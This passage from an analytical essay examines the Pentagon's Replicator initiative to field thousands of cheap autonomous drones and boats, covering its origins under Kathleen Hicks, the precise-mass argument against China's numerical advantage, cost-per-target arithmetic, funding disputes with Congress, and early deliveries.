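# The Pentagon's case for fielding cheap autonomous systems fast: Kathleen Hicks and the Replicator initiative

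## What Hicks announced in 2023, and why

The Replicator initiative is a United States Department of Defense effort to get large numbers of cheap uncrewed machines to American forces quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it in Washington on 28 August 2023 (Wikipedia incorrectly gives 23 August). The first round, Replicator 1, ran until August 2025. Its goal was to field thousands of drones, boats and similar systems to help offset the size of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin launched the second round, Replicator 2, in September 2024 to defend bases and troop concentrations against small drones. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the work.

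Hicks was Deputy Secretary from February 2021 to January 2025. The post ranks second in the department, and most of its power comes from the Secretary. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Secretary of Defense* section gives the Deputy whatever duties and powers the Secretary prescribes, and has the Deputy take over if the Secretary dies, resigns or cannot serve. A 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Disestablishment of the CMO*, describes the Deputy as the department's chief operating officer. Only Congress can appropriate money, but in practice a Deputy with the Secretary's backing can direct money inside the department and overrule officials who are holding something up. Replicator was an attempt to use that authority. At a Defense Writers Group (2023) session with reporters that November, the moderator recalled a remark by Robert Gates, a former Secretary of Defense, that everybody in the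 Pentagon can say no, and only the Secretary and the Deputy can say yes.

### One announcement in two speeches

Hicks spoke on 28 August to the National Defense Industrial Association, a defence industry group, and on 6 September to a conference run by the trade paper Defense News. The two speeches began as one. Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history of the initiative, recount that the August draft grew too long, so they moved much of the detail into the September speech. (Aaron Sherman was her speechwriter.)

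The target was to field attritable autonomous systems, a term explained below, "at a scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains", within 18 to 24 months. That put the deadline between February and August 2025. In the extracts printed in Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems* (2023), Hicks gave China's biggest advantage as the reason. She called that advantage mass: more ships, more missiles, more people. She proposed that the United States build a different kind of mass instead of matching China ship for ship. Its machines would be harder to plan for, hit and beat, they would put fewer people in the line of fire, and engineers could change them much faster than a warship or a fighter jet.

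Replicator was meant to prevent a war at least as much as to win one. Hicks wanted China's leaders to weigh the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day", a line that VOA's *Innovation Key to U.S. Defense in Competition with the PRC* also quoted. In September she added that such systems could help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor. She was evidently thinking of a war over Taiwan, and The War Zone's *Replicator is DoD's big play to build thousands of autonomous weapons* (2023) noted that the two-year deadline fell when many forecasters expected China to move against the island.

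Hicks's slogan for the new machines was "small, smart, cheap, and many". She also said that America still benefits from platforms that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", a concession that summaries tend to omit. Replicator, she said, would speed up a shift that was going too slowly. In November she told the Defense Writers Group more firmly that the new systems complement long-range missiles and strike aircraft and do not substitute for them. Showing that small drones cannot replace a submarine therefore does not refute her claim.

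In her September speech, Hicks explained how Replicator would work. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she said it was not a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for an established acquisition programme with its own budget lines. It would create no new bureaucracy and request no new money in fiscal 2024. Instead, senior leaders would concentrate on one operational problem and push existing projects through to production. Mobility Engineering Technology's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program* quotes her on the products' intended lifespan of three to five years, compared with 30 to 50 for a ship or aircraft. She also promised to repeat the process with another problem after the first 18 months.

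### What counts as attritable, autonomous and ADA2

"Attritable" comes from attrition, the wearing down of a force by losses. An attritable system is cheap enough that a commander can accept losing it, though it may well survive to be used again. In December 2024 the Department of Defense similarly described these platforms as uncrewed and affordable, so that commanders can tolerate more risk in using them. The moderator at a Brookings (2025) event explained the term as meaning that not everyone has to come back home.

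Defining "attritable" by someone's willingness to lose a system makes it hard to decide what to buy, because a rich air force can afford to lose what a poor one cannot. The word also made some officers uneasy. The War Zone reported that the Air Force had begun to prefer "affordable mass" because "attritable" implied more readiness to lose aircraft than it might really have. Hicks's working test was price. She told the Defense Writers Group to think of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per unit, not millions. That excluded the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, large drones intended to fly alongside crewed fighters. But when a reporter pressed her for the firm distinction between those drones and Replicator, she said only that they were outside Replicator. The boundary was partly administrative, and people inside the Pentagon knew that it affected funding. Hicks and Sherman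 recall that at the first steering meeting, one military service wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with its other modernisation plans.

An autonomous system carries out some of its tasks without continuous human control. Such systems range from a drone that holds its course when an enemy jams its radio link to a group of boats that divides up a search area without instructions. Hicks wanted systems that would keep working with little or no bandwidth, but her target set no minimum level of autonomy. The low and high ends of the range were far apart in 2023. At the November session, a reporter told Hicks about a maker of uncrewed vessels who could have 500 of them fall into formation "tomorrow" but thought the complicated cooperation everyone wanted was a long way off. Hicks replied that the vehicle is largely a bus for the technology it carries, and that software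 improves faster than hulls do.

ADA2 stands for "all-domain attritable autonomous", with the 2 representing the last two As. The domains are air, land, sea (on and under the surface) and space. "All-domain" describes the systems as a group, since no single machine works everywhere, and Hicks said she would not force a project into every domain. The label also plays on A2/AD, military planners' abbreviation for "anti-access/area denial", meaning the missiles and sensors that China could use to keep American forces at a distance. ADA2 was supposed to help get past them.

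Three kinds of machine show where these definitions hold and where they strain.

A loitering munition flies to an area, circles until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. Hicks cited one, the American-made Switchblade, among the technologies that had helped Ukraine. Every loitering munition that works as intended is destroyed, so "expendable" describes it more exactly than talk of tolerating a higher risk of loss. It is cheap enough to qualify, and the Pentagon did accept single-use weapons. Axios' *Future of Defense* lists the Barracuda-500, an autonomous missile from the defence company Anduril, among the Replicator systems. Whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous is more doubtful, because if an operator steers it by video all the way to the target, it is essentially a remotely piloted weapon.

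A reusable scout drone such as Anduril's Ghost-X, also on the Axios list, fits best. It normally returns, but a commander can still send it where it might be lost. It carries cameras, though their images may be used to direct other units' fire.

Whether an uncrewed boat meets Hicks's test depends on what it costs and what it carries. Hicks pointed to Task Force 59, a US Navy unit in the Middle East that was operating sail drones and wave gliders, slow craft that carry sensors. A small, fast boat filled with explosives becomes a floating loitering munition. An uncrewed ship that costs tens of millions of dollars fails the test, no matter how well it steers itself.

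Hicks insisted that ADA2 systems and weapons "are not synonymous". Her September examples support this: solar-powered sensor pods at sea, ground vehicles carrying supplies, and satellites launched scores at a time. Much of the press still treated the two as the same. The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* described an initiative to create thousands of AI-powered weapons systems, and The War Zone put "autonomous weapons" in its headline. Hicks's distinction is fair, but the Pentagon did include some weapons in the ADA2 category, so the distinction alone does not address concerns about them.

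### Where the idea came from

Hicks and Sherman wrote the fullest account of Replicator's origin, and both have a stake in the initiative. Their account is good evidence of what the founders intended, but judging whether Replicator worked requires other sources.

Their account starts with procurement. In 2021 Hicks had the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Heidi Shyu, map how new technology gets from the laboratory to soldiers. The map showed several "valleys of death" where promising projects stall: between basic research and advanced development, between prototype and program of record, and between an established program and production in useful numbers. On a trip to California in April 2022, Hicks noticed that companies were no longer raising problems she hadn't already heard about. In a pilot scheme begun that month, the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, senior leaders cleared obstacles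 for selected programs that had stalled, bringing them forward by two to four years on average.

In June 2023, Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, concluded that efforts to repair the whole process had been slow, while the pathfinder's attention to particular programs had worked. She proposed that the department's leaders make one big bet on one kind of capability and deliver it soon enough to win over people who had stopped believing in reform. She and Hicks first called the plan a "Trojan Horse", then "The Thing", and chose the capability only after that.

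Hicks quickly thought of uncrewed systems. The military command for the Indo-Pacific was already asking for them, and the services had, in her view, neglected them for decades. Gates had struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in the service's future. Hicks had watched the Navy lower its requirements for UCLASS, a planned carrier-based drone for surveillance and strike missions, which ended up as a refuelling tanker. A National War College case study, which Hicks and Sherman quote, cites this as proof that bureaucracies resist innovations that threaten the status quo. But Hicks and Sherman allow that the decisions may have been the wisest ones for that program. UCLASS is therefore weak evidence that the Navy chose wrongly, but it explains why Hicks expected resistance and planned around it.

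The plan involved a good deal of secrecy because Hicks wanted to make the promise in public before anyone could weaken it. Before the launch, the department's leaders agreed to a charter for a steering group, under Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that would tackle one operational gap at a time. The charter did not mention the name Replicator or the choice of attritable autonomy as the first gap. A small circle read the speech in advance, and the front offices of the service secretaries received the final text the evening before. One drawback of this approach was that Hicks announced a number and a date before the department had chosen any systems.

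Hicks modelled Replicator on another of Gates's campaigns, his push for mine-resistant armoured vehicles, known as MRAPs. In 2007 he made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and he later wrote that not one senior official had supported the idea. The department bought thousands of them, and casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. Hicks and Sherman admit that the comparison is too favourable to Replicator in some respects. MRAPs used proven technology and had an almost unlimited wartime budget, conditions that their former program manager in the Marine Corps thought most programs could never reproduce. Replicator had a peacetime budget and depended on software that was still maturing. Hicks followed Gates in setting the goal from the top and then watching the execution. But she had the services run their own programs, because Gates's centralised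 drive for more surveillance drones had left little lasting change in their buying offices.

### Two aims under one name

That last choice makes sense only because Hicks wanted both to field thousands of systems and to change how the Pentagon buys. The name covered both aims, since the initiative would replicate hardware and then the method. It came partly from a machine in the film *The Prestige* that copies top hats, and partly from *Star Trek*. Hicks said in September that the initiative was about "replicating best practice just as much as products". The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) calls Replicator a department-wide process, with attritable autonomy as its "first iteration".

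The two aims call for different evidence. Hicks told reporters that the test of the first was whether the department fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, which anyone with access to the figures can check. The second aim has no numerical target. She hoped that a visible success would convince commercial firms and their investors that the Pentagon could move faster than its two-year budget cycle, and that the services would then spend much more of their own money on autonomy. Either aim could be met without the other. The MRAP effort delivered its vehicles without changing the purchasing system much. Even if Replicator missed its target, the services might still have learned something from it about buying quickly.

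### The case as three premises

Michael Horowitz, then the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for force development and emerging capabilities, supplied much of the analysis behind the target. He had long argued for what he calls "precise mass", large numbers of cheap, accurate systems, and his advice on what was technically ready helped shape the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains". He, Hicks and their colleagues argued for fielding such systems without waiting for the ordinary process. Their case needs all three of its premises, which are that the force is worth having, that it can be fielded in time, and that fielding it in time does not require compromising safety.

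1. Numbers matter again. China's advantage in ships, missiles and people is large enough to affect whether it goes to war and whether it wins, and cheap autonomous systems can offset part of that advantage.
2. Two years is enough. Suitable systems already exist or nearly do, and the main obstacles are ones that determined leaders can remove using the money and legal powers they already have.
3. Speed need not cost responsibility. The Pentagon can field these systems on that schedule and still keep to its own rules on testing, review and human judgment, chiefly Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

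## Does the United States need cheap mass against China?

The argument that numbers matter again starts with ship counts. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on China's military put the Chinese navy at more than 370 ships and submarines and projected 435 by 2030. The US Navy had 291 in May 2026 (Horowitz 2026, *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*), and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to have 283 in 2027, the year by which Xi Jinping has told China's military to be able to invade Taiwan.

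These totals overstate China's strength in one respect, because American ships are larger on average and include more aircraft carriers. But China's fleet stays mostly near home, while the American fleet is spread around the world. When Horowitz wrote, a third American carrier group was heading to the Middle East for the war with Iran. China would also be fighting near its own airfields and missile launchers. It has fielded at least six modern types of anti-ship missile in 15 years. The PLA has about two million people on active duty, compared with about 1.3 million in the American military. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, the naval analyst Bryan Clark thinks the PLA could hold off Taiwan's allies long enough to blockade the island or attempt an invasion.

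Better ships can make up for smaller numbers, but they have to be much better. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a fight in which every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it, so a side's fighting strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. A fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships four times as good to match its opponent. If the United States sent half of its 291 ships against 370 Chinese ships, each American ship would have to be more than six times as effective as a Chinese one.

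That total is crude because it counts a minesweeper and a carrier as one ship each. Still, there is some historical support for comparing fleets by size. Vermilion's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* summarises a study by Sam Tangredi of the Naval War College, who surveyed 28 naval wars since 500 BC and found that the larger fleet won 25 of them. Larger fleets usually won even when the smaller one had better technology. But rich states tend to have both big fleets and other advantages, so the study can't isolate the effect of numbers. It also doesn't establish that a thousand drones count as a fleet.

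### Why not build more ships?

General David Berger, commandant of the Marine Corps until 2023, had concluded by about 2019 that the United States could not outbuild China. Speaking at Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), he contrasted America's market-driven defence industry with China's, which Xi can direct to "focus and scale" quickly. The American lead in technology was also shrinking. Berger saw robotics as a way to make a force bigger and put it in more places with the same number of people.

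The state of American shipyards supports his argument. They build about 1.2 Virginia-class attack submarines a year, while the Navy needs two, and Horowitz estimates that a new yard would take a decade or more to build. *Why the Golden Fleet Will Sail*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that a big ship with many missile tubes can also deliver mass, and may do so more cheaply per salvo. That may be right about cost, but such ships won't help before 2030 if the yards are full.

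U.S. Indo-Pacific Command has a plan, called Hellscape, for using cheap machines in the meantime. Its commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and make the PLA miserable for a month while other American forces arrived. In Horowitz's account, small uncrewed boats serve more as munitions than as ships. Chinese planners would have to prepare for attacks from many more directions, by machines too numerous to find and destroy beforehand, and would be less sure that an invasion fleet could cross the strait.

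The last step in the argument, that a harder crossing would deter China, rests on judgement. Some critics doubt that a robot boat reassures allies or worries an enemy as much as a crewed ship, because sailors' deaths would draw the United States into the war. Horowitz replies that putting sailors on ships likely to be sunk is a poor way to deter anyone. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) contends that wars fought with machines will be easier to start and harder to finish. If so, cheap drones could make aggression easier for Beijing in some ways and harder in others.

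### Precise mass

Horowitz left the Pentagon in 2024 and has gone on arguing for precise mass, an idea that he had helped put into practice there.

For most of history, armies made up for poor aim by firing more. According to Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, fewer than 20 percent of bombs in the Second World War landed within 1,000 feet of their targets. From the 1970s, the United States instead used guided weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger army. But accuracy was expensive. A military needed satellites or aircraft to find the target, a bomber or submarine to carry the weapon, a munition that could steer itself, and people trained to make them work together. Washington therefore accepted a smaller force. Horowitz and Schwartz scored countries on eight such technologies and found that the United States had held a strong lead since at least the late 1980s, which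 probably discouraged some rivals from trying to build the same capabilities.

Civilian industry then made the parts cheap. A drone maker can buy a satellite-navigation receiver, a camera and a small engine off the shelf, rent satellite images, and add software that does some of the work of a trained crew. Horowitz concludes that a country no longer has to choose between many weapons and accurate ones.

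His main evidence is Ukraine, which by late 2024 could build four million drones a year and was reportedly losing ten thousand a month. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reports that Russia increased launches of its version of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone from 130 a week in March 2024 to more than 1,100 a week six months later. Horowitz and Schwartz calculate that such a campaign is affordable even if only 10 or 20 percent of the drones get through, because the missiles that shoot them down often cost many times more. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, by Horowitz and Kahn, estimates that in the Iran war a Patriot interceptor cost about $4 million and a Shahed $35,000.

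He still sees a role for expensive weapons. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive because they are hard to find, and cheap drones can use up the enemy's interceptors before the better missiles arrive. But having many drones isn't enough by itself. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* attributes the effect of Iran's drones to the production, targeting and doctrine behind them, and to their use alongside other weapons.

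### What a destroyed target costs

The economic argument comes down to a formula for the average cost of destroying a target. If a weapon costs *c*, has a chance *a* of reaching its target and, if it does, a chance *k* of destroying it, then destroying one target takes 1/(*a* × *k*) shots on average and costs *c*/(*a* × *k*).

The example here is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, which the Arizona firm SpektreWorks modelled on the Shahed. *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* traces it to APFIT, a programme for fielding new technology quickly, so it tests the idea behind Replicator but provides little evidence about what Replicator bought. A Central Command spokesman quoted in TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat* said it costs about $35,000. The table compares it with the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), at a rounded $3 million.

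| Weapon and target | Chance of arriving (assumed) | Chance of destroying target on arrival (assumed) | Average cost per target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCAS against a landing craft | 20% | 50% | $350,000 |
| LRASM against a landing craft | 80% | 90% | $4.2 million |
| LUCAS against a destroyer | 5% | 1% | $70 million |
| LRASM against a destroyer | 60% | 50% | $10 million |

All the probabilities are assumptions. The 20 percent is based on Ukraine, which shoots down about 80 percent of Shaheds, and the rest are guesses chosen to show how the answer changes. The drone is 12 times cheaper against a landing craft but seven times more expensive against a destroyer, where the attacker would need 2,000 of them. We therefore can't conclude much from the drone's price without knowing what it will be used for.

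The formula also treats each shot as independent, so it underestimates the effect of a large salvo. Suppose a group of ships has enough interceptors to stop 80 drones. If 100 attack at once, 20 get through. If 200 attack, 120 get through, and each drone's chance of doing so triples from 20 to 60 percent. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, built his equations for missile combat around this limit on how many missiles a defender can stop, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies them, along with Lanchester's, to the fighting in Ukraine. Drones that can't sink a destroyer might still use up its interceptors or destroy its radar, making it easier for an LRASM to sink the ship.

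Supply matters as much as price. For a study published in January 2023, CSIS researchers ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times with varying assumptions. The invasion failed in most rounds, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and the United States typically ran out of LRASMs within the first week. The games were not designed to test cheap drones, so they show the shortage but not whether drones would fill it. Horowitz and Kahn report that Lockheed Martin hopes to make about 500 LRASMs a year, but only after a few years of investment. Russia aims to make up to 1,000 Shahed-type drones a day.

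### Five hundred miles in a large ocean

LUCAS has a reported range of 500 miles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Accelerates LUCAS Loitering Munition Deployment for Modern Battlefield Combat* gives a more cautious figure of over 350 nautical miles (about 400 miles). Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan. Okinawa is about 400 miles away and the northern Philippines are closer, but the Japanese or Philippine government would have to agree to the launches and accept the risk of Chinese missile retaliation. A ship could carry the drones within range, and a test launch from USS *Santa Barbara* in the Persian Gulf in December 2025 showed that they can be fired at sea, but a ship off Taiwan would itself be a target.

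The Shahed flies roughly twice as far as LUCAS, so *Iran's Drone Advantage* urges the Pentagon to concentrate on the longest-range versions for the Indo-Pacific. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Replicator bought, has an even shorter range than LUCAS. It costs up to $120,000 and flies less than 60 miles, so it couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait. Troops already on Taiwan could fire it at landing craft near the beach, but only if it had been delivered before the fighting started.

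Distance also gives the target time to move. LUCAS can fly for up to six hours, in which time a ship making 20 knots would travel 120 nautical miles. The drone would then need either a radio link to receive the ship's new position or sensors and software good enough to find it. Chinese forces would try to jam the link and the drone's satellite navigation. The drone also carries a payload of only about 18 kilograms, compared with a warhead of about 450 kilograms on LRASM. Army Recognition's *U.S. LUCAS Drone Gets Shield AI Hivemind Control* says the drone's survival will depend on route planning, resistance to jamming, the number launched together and good targeting intelligence, among other things. Most of these add costs that the $35,000 price doesn't include.

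Supporters suggest solving the launch problem by making the drones near the fight or carrying weapons forward on uncrewed ships. *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026) reports a $9 million contract for the robotics company Machina to prove that it can build LUCAS at remote locations. Horowitz wants the Navy to buy many vessels like *Defiant*, a 180-foot test craft that could hold eight missile tubes. But he concedes that, even after the Navy's earlier experimental ships, such vessels need more work before they are reliable under jamming and cyber attack. *Defiant* also cost about $25 million without weapons or mission equipment, far above Hicks's ceiling for an attritable system. Preparing to fight in the Pacific keeps pushing the price up, which seems to me the most serious problem with the argument.

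### If China builds drones too

Berger's reasoning has the awkward implication that if China wins at mass production, a contest in mass-produced drones should favour it. Chinese firms, led by DJI, already make most of the world's small commercial drones, as well as many of the batteries, motors and magnets used in other countries' drones. According to an essay summarised by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), the United States will not have the kind of advantage in drones or artificial intelligence that it once had in stealth and guided weapons. Horowitz and Kahn put American spending on fielding precise mass at under 0.5 percent of the defence budget.

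The best reply is that the two sides would be trying to do different things. China would have to move an army across at least 80 miles of water in ships that are large, slow and hard to replace, while the United States and Taiwan would only have to stop enough of those ships. Chinese drones could hit American bases, swamp Taiwan's air defences and hunt the boats of Hellscape, but they can't carry the army. This reply works for an invasion but is much weaker for a blockade, in which China could use its own cheap drones to threaten merchant ships and wait. On this argument, cheap American drones would not cancel China's lead in numbers, as Hicks's language of offsetting mass suggested they would, but they might still deny China the use of the strait.

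The war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide to a war with China. Most of Ukraine's drones fly a few miles from trenches that barely move, and trucks bring up the replacements. The Black Sea is a closer parallel. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used explosive boats in a campaign that by its own estimate damaged or destroyed a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But it launched them from its own coast, against a fleet that was not escorting an invasion at the time. Neither Iran nor the Houthis in Yemen has China's sensors, jammers or air force, so Horowitz overstates the similarity when he calls the fighting in the Gulf and the Red Sea "a direct rehearsal" for the Indo-Pacific.

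Defenders also adapt. Russia jammed the guidance of the accurate American rockets and shells that Ukraine had been firing, and Ukraine has offered interceptor drones to countries tired of firing Patriots at Shaheds. By the formula, if better defences cut the share of LUCAS drones reaching a landing craft from 20 percent to 5, the cost per target rises from $350,000 to $1.4 million, still well below the missile's $4.2 million. The drone loses its cost advantage only when fewer than about 1.7 percent arrive. Cheap interceptors do more to weaken the other half of Horowitz's argument, which depends on the defender spending more than the attacker. Even the Coyote, which Horowitz and Kahn describe as inexpensive, costs $125,000 a shot, but China may be able to defend itself for less.

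### LUCAS in the Iran war

American forces first fired LUCAS in a confirmed combat strike on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran. Officials have since praised it but disclosed very little. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke of countless one-way drones launched with massive effects, The Jerusalem Post reported. But DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that LUCAS was not in full-rate production and that "we shipped what we had". Cooper also said that American forces had fired about 2,000 munitions in the first 100 hours, and dozens of drones would be a few percent of that total.

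The drones flew alongside Tomahawk cruise missiles, an official told Defense One (2026), in a campaign that also used crewed aircraft. That fits Horowitz's view of cheap weapons as a complement, but it makes the drones' contribution hard to isolate. When Central Command used LUCAS again in April, its spokesman would not say how many took part or what kinds of targets they struck, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander says ‘hundreds’ of U.S. drones are involved in Iran war*. Without a hit rate, nobody outside the military can replace the assumed probabilities in the table with real ones.

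The evidence on production is better. LUCAS went from concept to operational use in about 18 months. In May, nine months after Replicator's deadline, Horowitz, who had helped to shape that initiative, called LUCAS the American military's first precise mass system. By November the Pentagon had fielded more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command during the year, according to a statement in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The statement also says such weapons are turning the cost of battle in America's favour, but it gives no breakdown by model and no figure for targets destroyed.

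Those drones went to the Middle East, and the Pentagon says that deliveries to the Pacific will expand. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*, report that the Army's plans for them there include attacks on enemy warships. LUCAS's small warhead, slow speed and dependence on fresh targeting information are its greatest disadvantages in that role, more so than in its other uses.

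## Could it be done in two years?

Hicks had promised cheap drones by August 2025, and the Pentagon rarely buys anything that fast. At an October 2023 House Armed Services Committee hearing on Replicator, published as *Can It Work?* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that major programmes take an average of 11 years to go from their start to first operational use. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute said it takes almost eight years before that to get a decision and the money. Hicks hoped to skip most of those years by starting with machines that the armed services were already developing.

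### Approvals in parallel

The services nominated systems, and the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, explained what they needed. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chose among the nominations at a quarterly steering group. Doug Beck, the director of DIU, chaired a working group that met about once a month. His staff found out what was delaying each system and brought together the people who could fix it.

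Much of the time saved came from handling approvals at the same time instead of one after another. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military department each confirm that a system meets a real need, and each waits for the previous office's memo. If five offices take four weeks each, approval takes 20 weeks in sequence but only four if they all work at once. Replicator's officials settled the matter together on a secure call, while other teams worked out how many units each factory could make and looked for existing contracts the Pentagon could use.

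Hicks and Sherman write that identifying needs and choosing systems can normally take one to two years. The steering group first met in late September 2023 (their paper misprints the year as 2025), and Hicks approved the first batch of systems shortly before Christmas. This made the decision faster but not the production, since a factory that has to hire workers and find parts takes just as long however quickly the systems are approved.

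Hicks left the buying to the services, partly because Senate appropriators preferred it that way. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's deputy director, told the Brookings audience that every organisation had done what it always does, only faster and with more cooperation. This makes it hard to tell what Replicator added. The moderator asked her whether its budget was just a different way of cataloguing what was happening anyway. Hicks had partly answered that in November 2023, when she said in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table* that the teams would not touch programmes already healthy. The Switchblade 600 is the clearest case of a programme that needed Replicator's help. As Kumar remembered it, the manufacturer was still making them in single digits when Replicator took them up.

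### Where the money came from

In March 2024 Hicks put the cost of Replicator 1 at about $1 billion, split about equally between two years. The Pentagon had sent Congress its 2024 budget request before she announced the initiative. The first half of the money therefore had to come from programmes already in that budget or from reprogramming, moving money that Congress has appropriated for one purpose to another. Congress then passed the 2024 budget six months late.

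The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) records a request to reprogramme $300 million of 2023 money and a further $200 million in the 2024 budget. Hicks and Sherman, however, say that Senate appropriators did not wait for four committees to review the request. Instead, they cancelled the funding lines that the Pentagon had offered up and put the money into the 2024 act, which acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. They add that the Pentagon and Congress had agreed to publish a figure lower than the real one so that nobody could work out what the department was buying. If their account is right, the two sums overlap, and adding them to make $500 million may count some of the money twice.

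The second half of the money came even later. The Pentagon asked for $500 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defence budget for that year. A separate spending law provided $500 million for attritable autonomous systems on 4 July 2025, eight weeks before Replicator's deadline. In April 2025, Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that the initiative had spent $500 million so far.

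Hicks and Sherman also quote her as saying in November 2023 that Replicator would cost "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget, but the transcript has "less than 0.5 percent". When the reporter repeated the number, she answered "Less than 5 percent probably in this space in general", which was either a slip or a guess about autonomous systems as a whole. Half a percent of the 2024 defence budget, which Wicker put at $850 billion, would be $4.25 billion. Replicator's $500 million a year was about an eighth of that, or 0.059 percent of the budget, the figure DefenseScoop quoted Hicks giving in August 2024. Her original "less than 0.5 percent" was therefore true but very loose, and the later "about 0.5 percent" is wrong.

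The smaller figure supports her view that the money was easy enough to find, and it suggests how modest the planned force was. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (2025) put the planned total at 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600s. At up to $120,000 each, 1,500 Switchblades would cost $180 million at most. The Pentagon could therefore reach half its planned total with less than a fifth of the money by buying a weapon that can't cross the Taiwan Strait. Boats, undersea vehicles and software may matter more in the Pacific, but they add little to a count of "multiple thousands".

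### The objections of 2023

Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the October hearing, wanted Replicator to work but complained that two months after the announcement neither Congress nor industry had any details. Because there was no visible budget, one defence executive reportedly dismissed the initiative as "baseless PR spin". Hicks replied that "the money is in the programs", since each system already had its own funding. That was accurate, but it gave companies no figure to show their investors, who were among the people she most wanted to convince. She and Sherman now accept that announcing a total earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

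She had a better case for keeping the systems secret. If China's planners knew which machines were coming, they could try to steal the designs and start preparing defences. Members of Congress could learn more in classified sessions, and officials had given nearly 40 briefings on Capitol Hill by August 2024. Some of the silence was less deliberate, because DIU had no authority to classify information and nobody had noticed beforehand. Another Pentagon office had to write the classification rules and did not finish until spring 2024.

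Keeping the final total secret is harder to defend. Hicks had advertised "multiple thousands" because she wanted Beijing to believe it, and confirming that number would have revealed little about which systems the Pentagon had or where it kept them. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the lack of information as an issue for Congress.

Companies complained of confusion too. In December 2023 Politico ran a story headlined "Disorganized and Confusing", based partly on anonymous executives who had attended an off-the-record meeting with Hicks. Christian Brose, then president of Anduril, publicly told them to help or keep quiet, though his company was not neutral and later supplied several Replicator systems. The process may well have been confusing, but it did let newcomers in. By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 firms and made awards to over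 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry.

Gallagher's biggest concern was that long-range missiles would become "bill payers" for Replicator. Bryan Clark, who also testified, agreed the risk was real because munitions money is relatively easy to move. Hicks promised not to take money from those missiles, and she and Sherman say the department took it from less important accounts that were failing to spend it. Unspent money was plentiful, and Gallagher cited Greenwalt's estimate that the Pentagon had lost $127 billion in buying power over a decade by failing to spend what Congress gave it. After a classified briefing, Gallagher said Replicator was "moving in the right direction". The spending plan remains secret, so outsiders must largely trust these assurances.

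Gallagher had also raised a problem at the hearing that spare money could not solve. He said the Pentagon can get something done within 18 months only under daily pressure from the Secretary, and if that pressure could go to just one thing, he would choose long-range missiles. The war games in which the United States ran out of anti-ship missiles within a week suggest that he had good reason. Clark answered that more missiles would only improve a way of fighting that China had already planned for, whereas varied groups of uncrewed machines could present it with new problems. But the machines would have to work together, and Clark thought Replicator was not yet addressing that. Hicks's second batch, approved in mid-2024, put much more emphasis on software for communication and control, and DIU picked seven companies to supply it.

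### What had arrived by August 2025

The first deliveries came in May 2024, less than nine months after the announcement. Hicks did not disclose which systems had arrived, how many there were or who had received them, according to Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries*. The Pentagon has since confirmed that Replicator includes two loitering munitions, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, and two scout drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100. It has also acknowledged buying uncrewed boats but has not named them. Replicator reportedly includes an undersea vehicle, the Dive-LD, as well.

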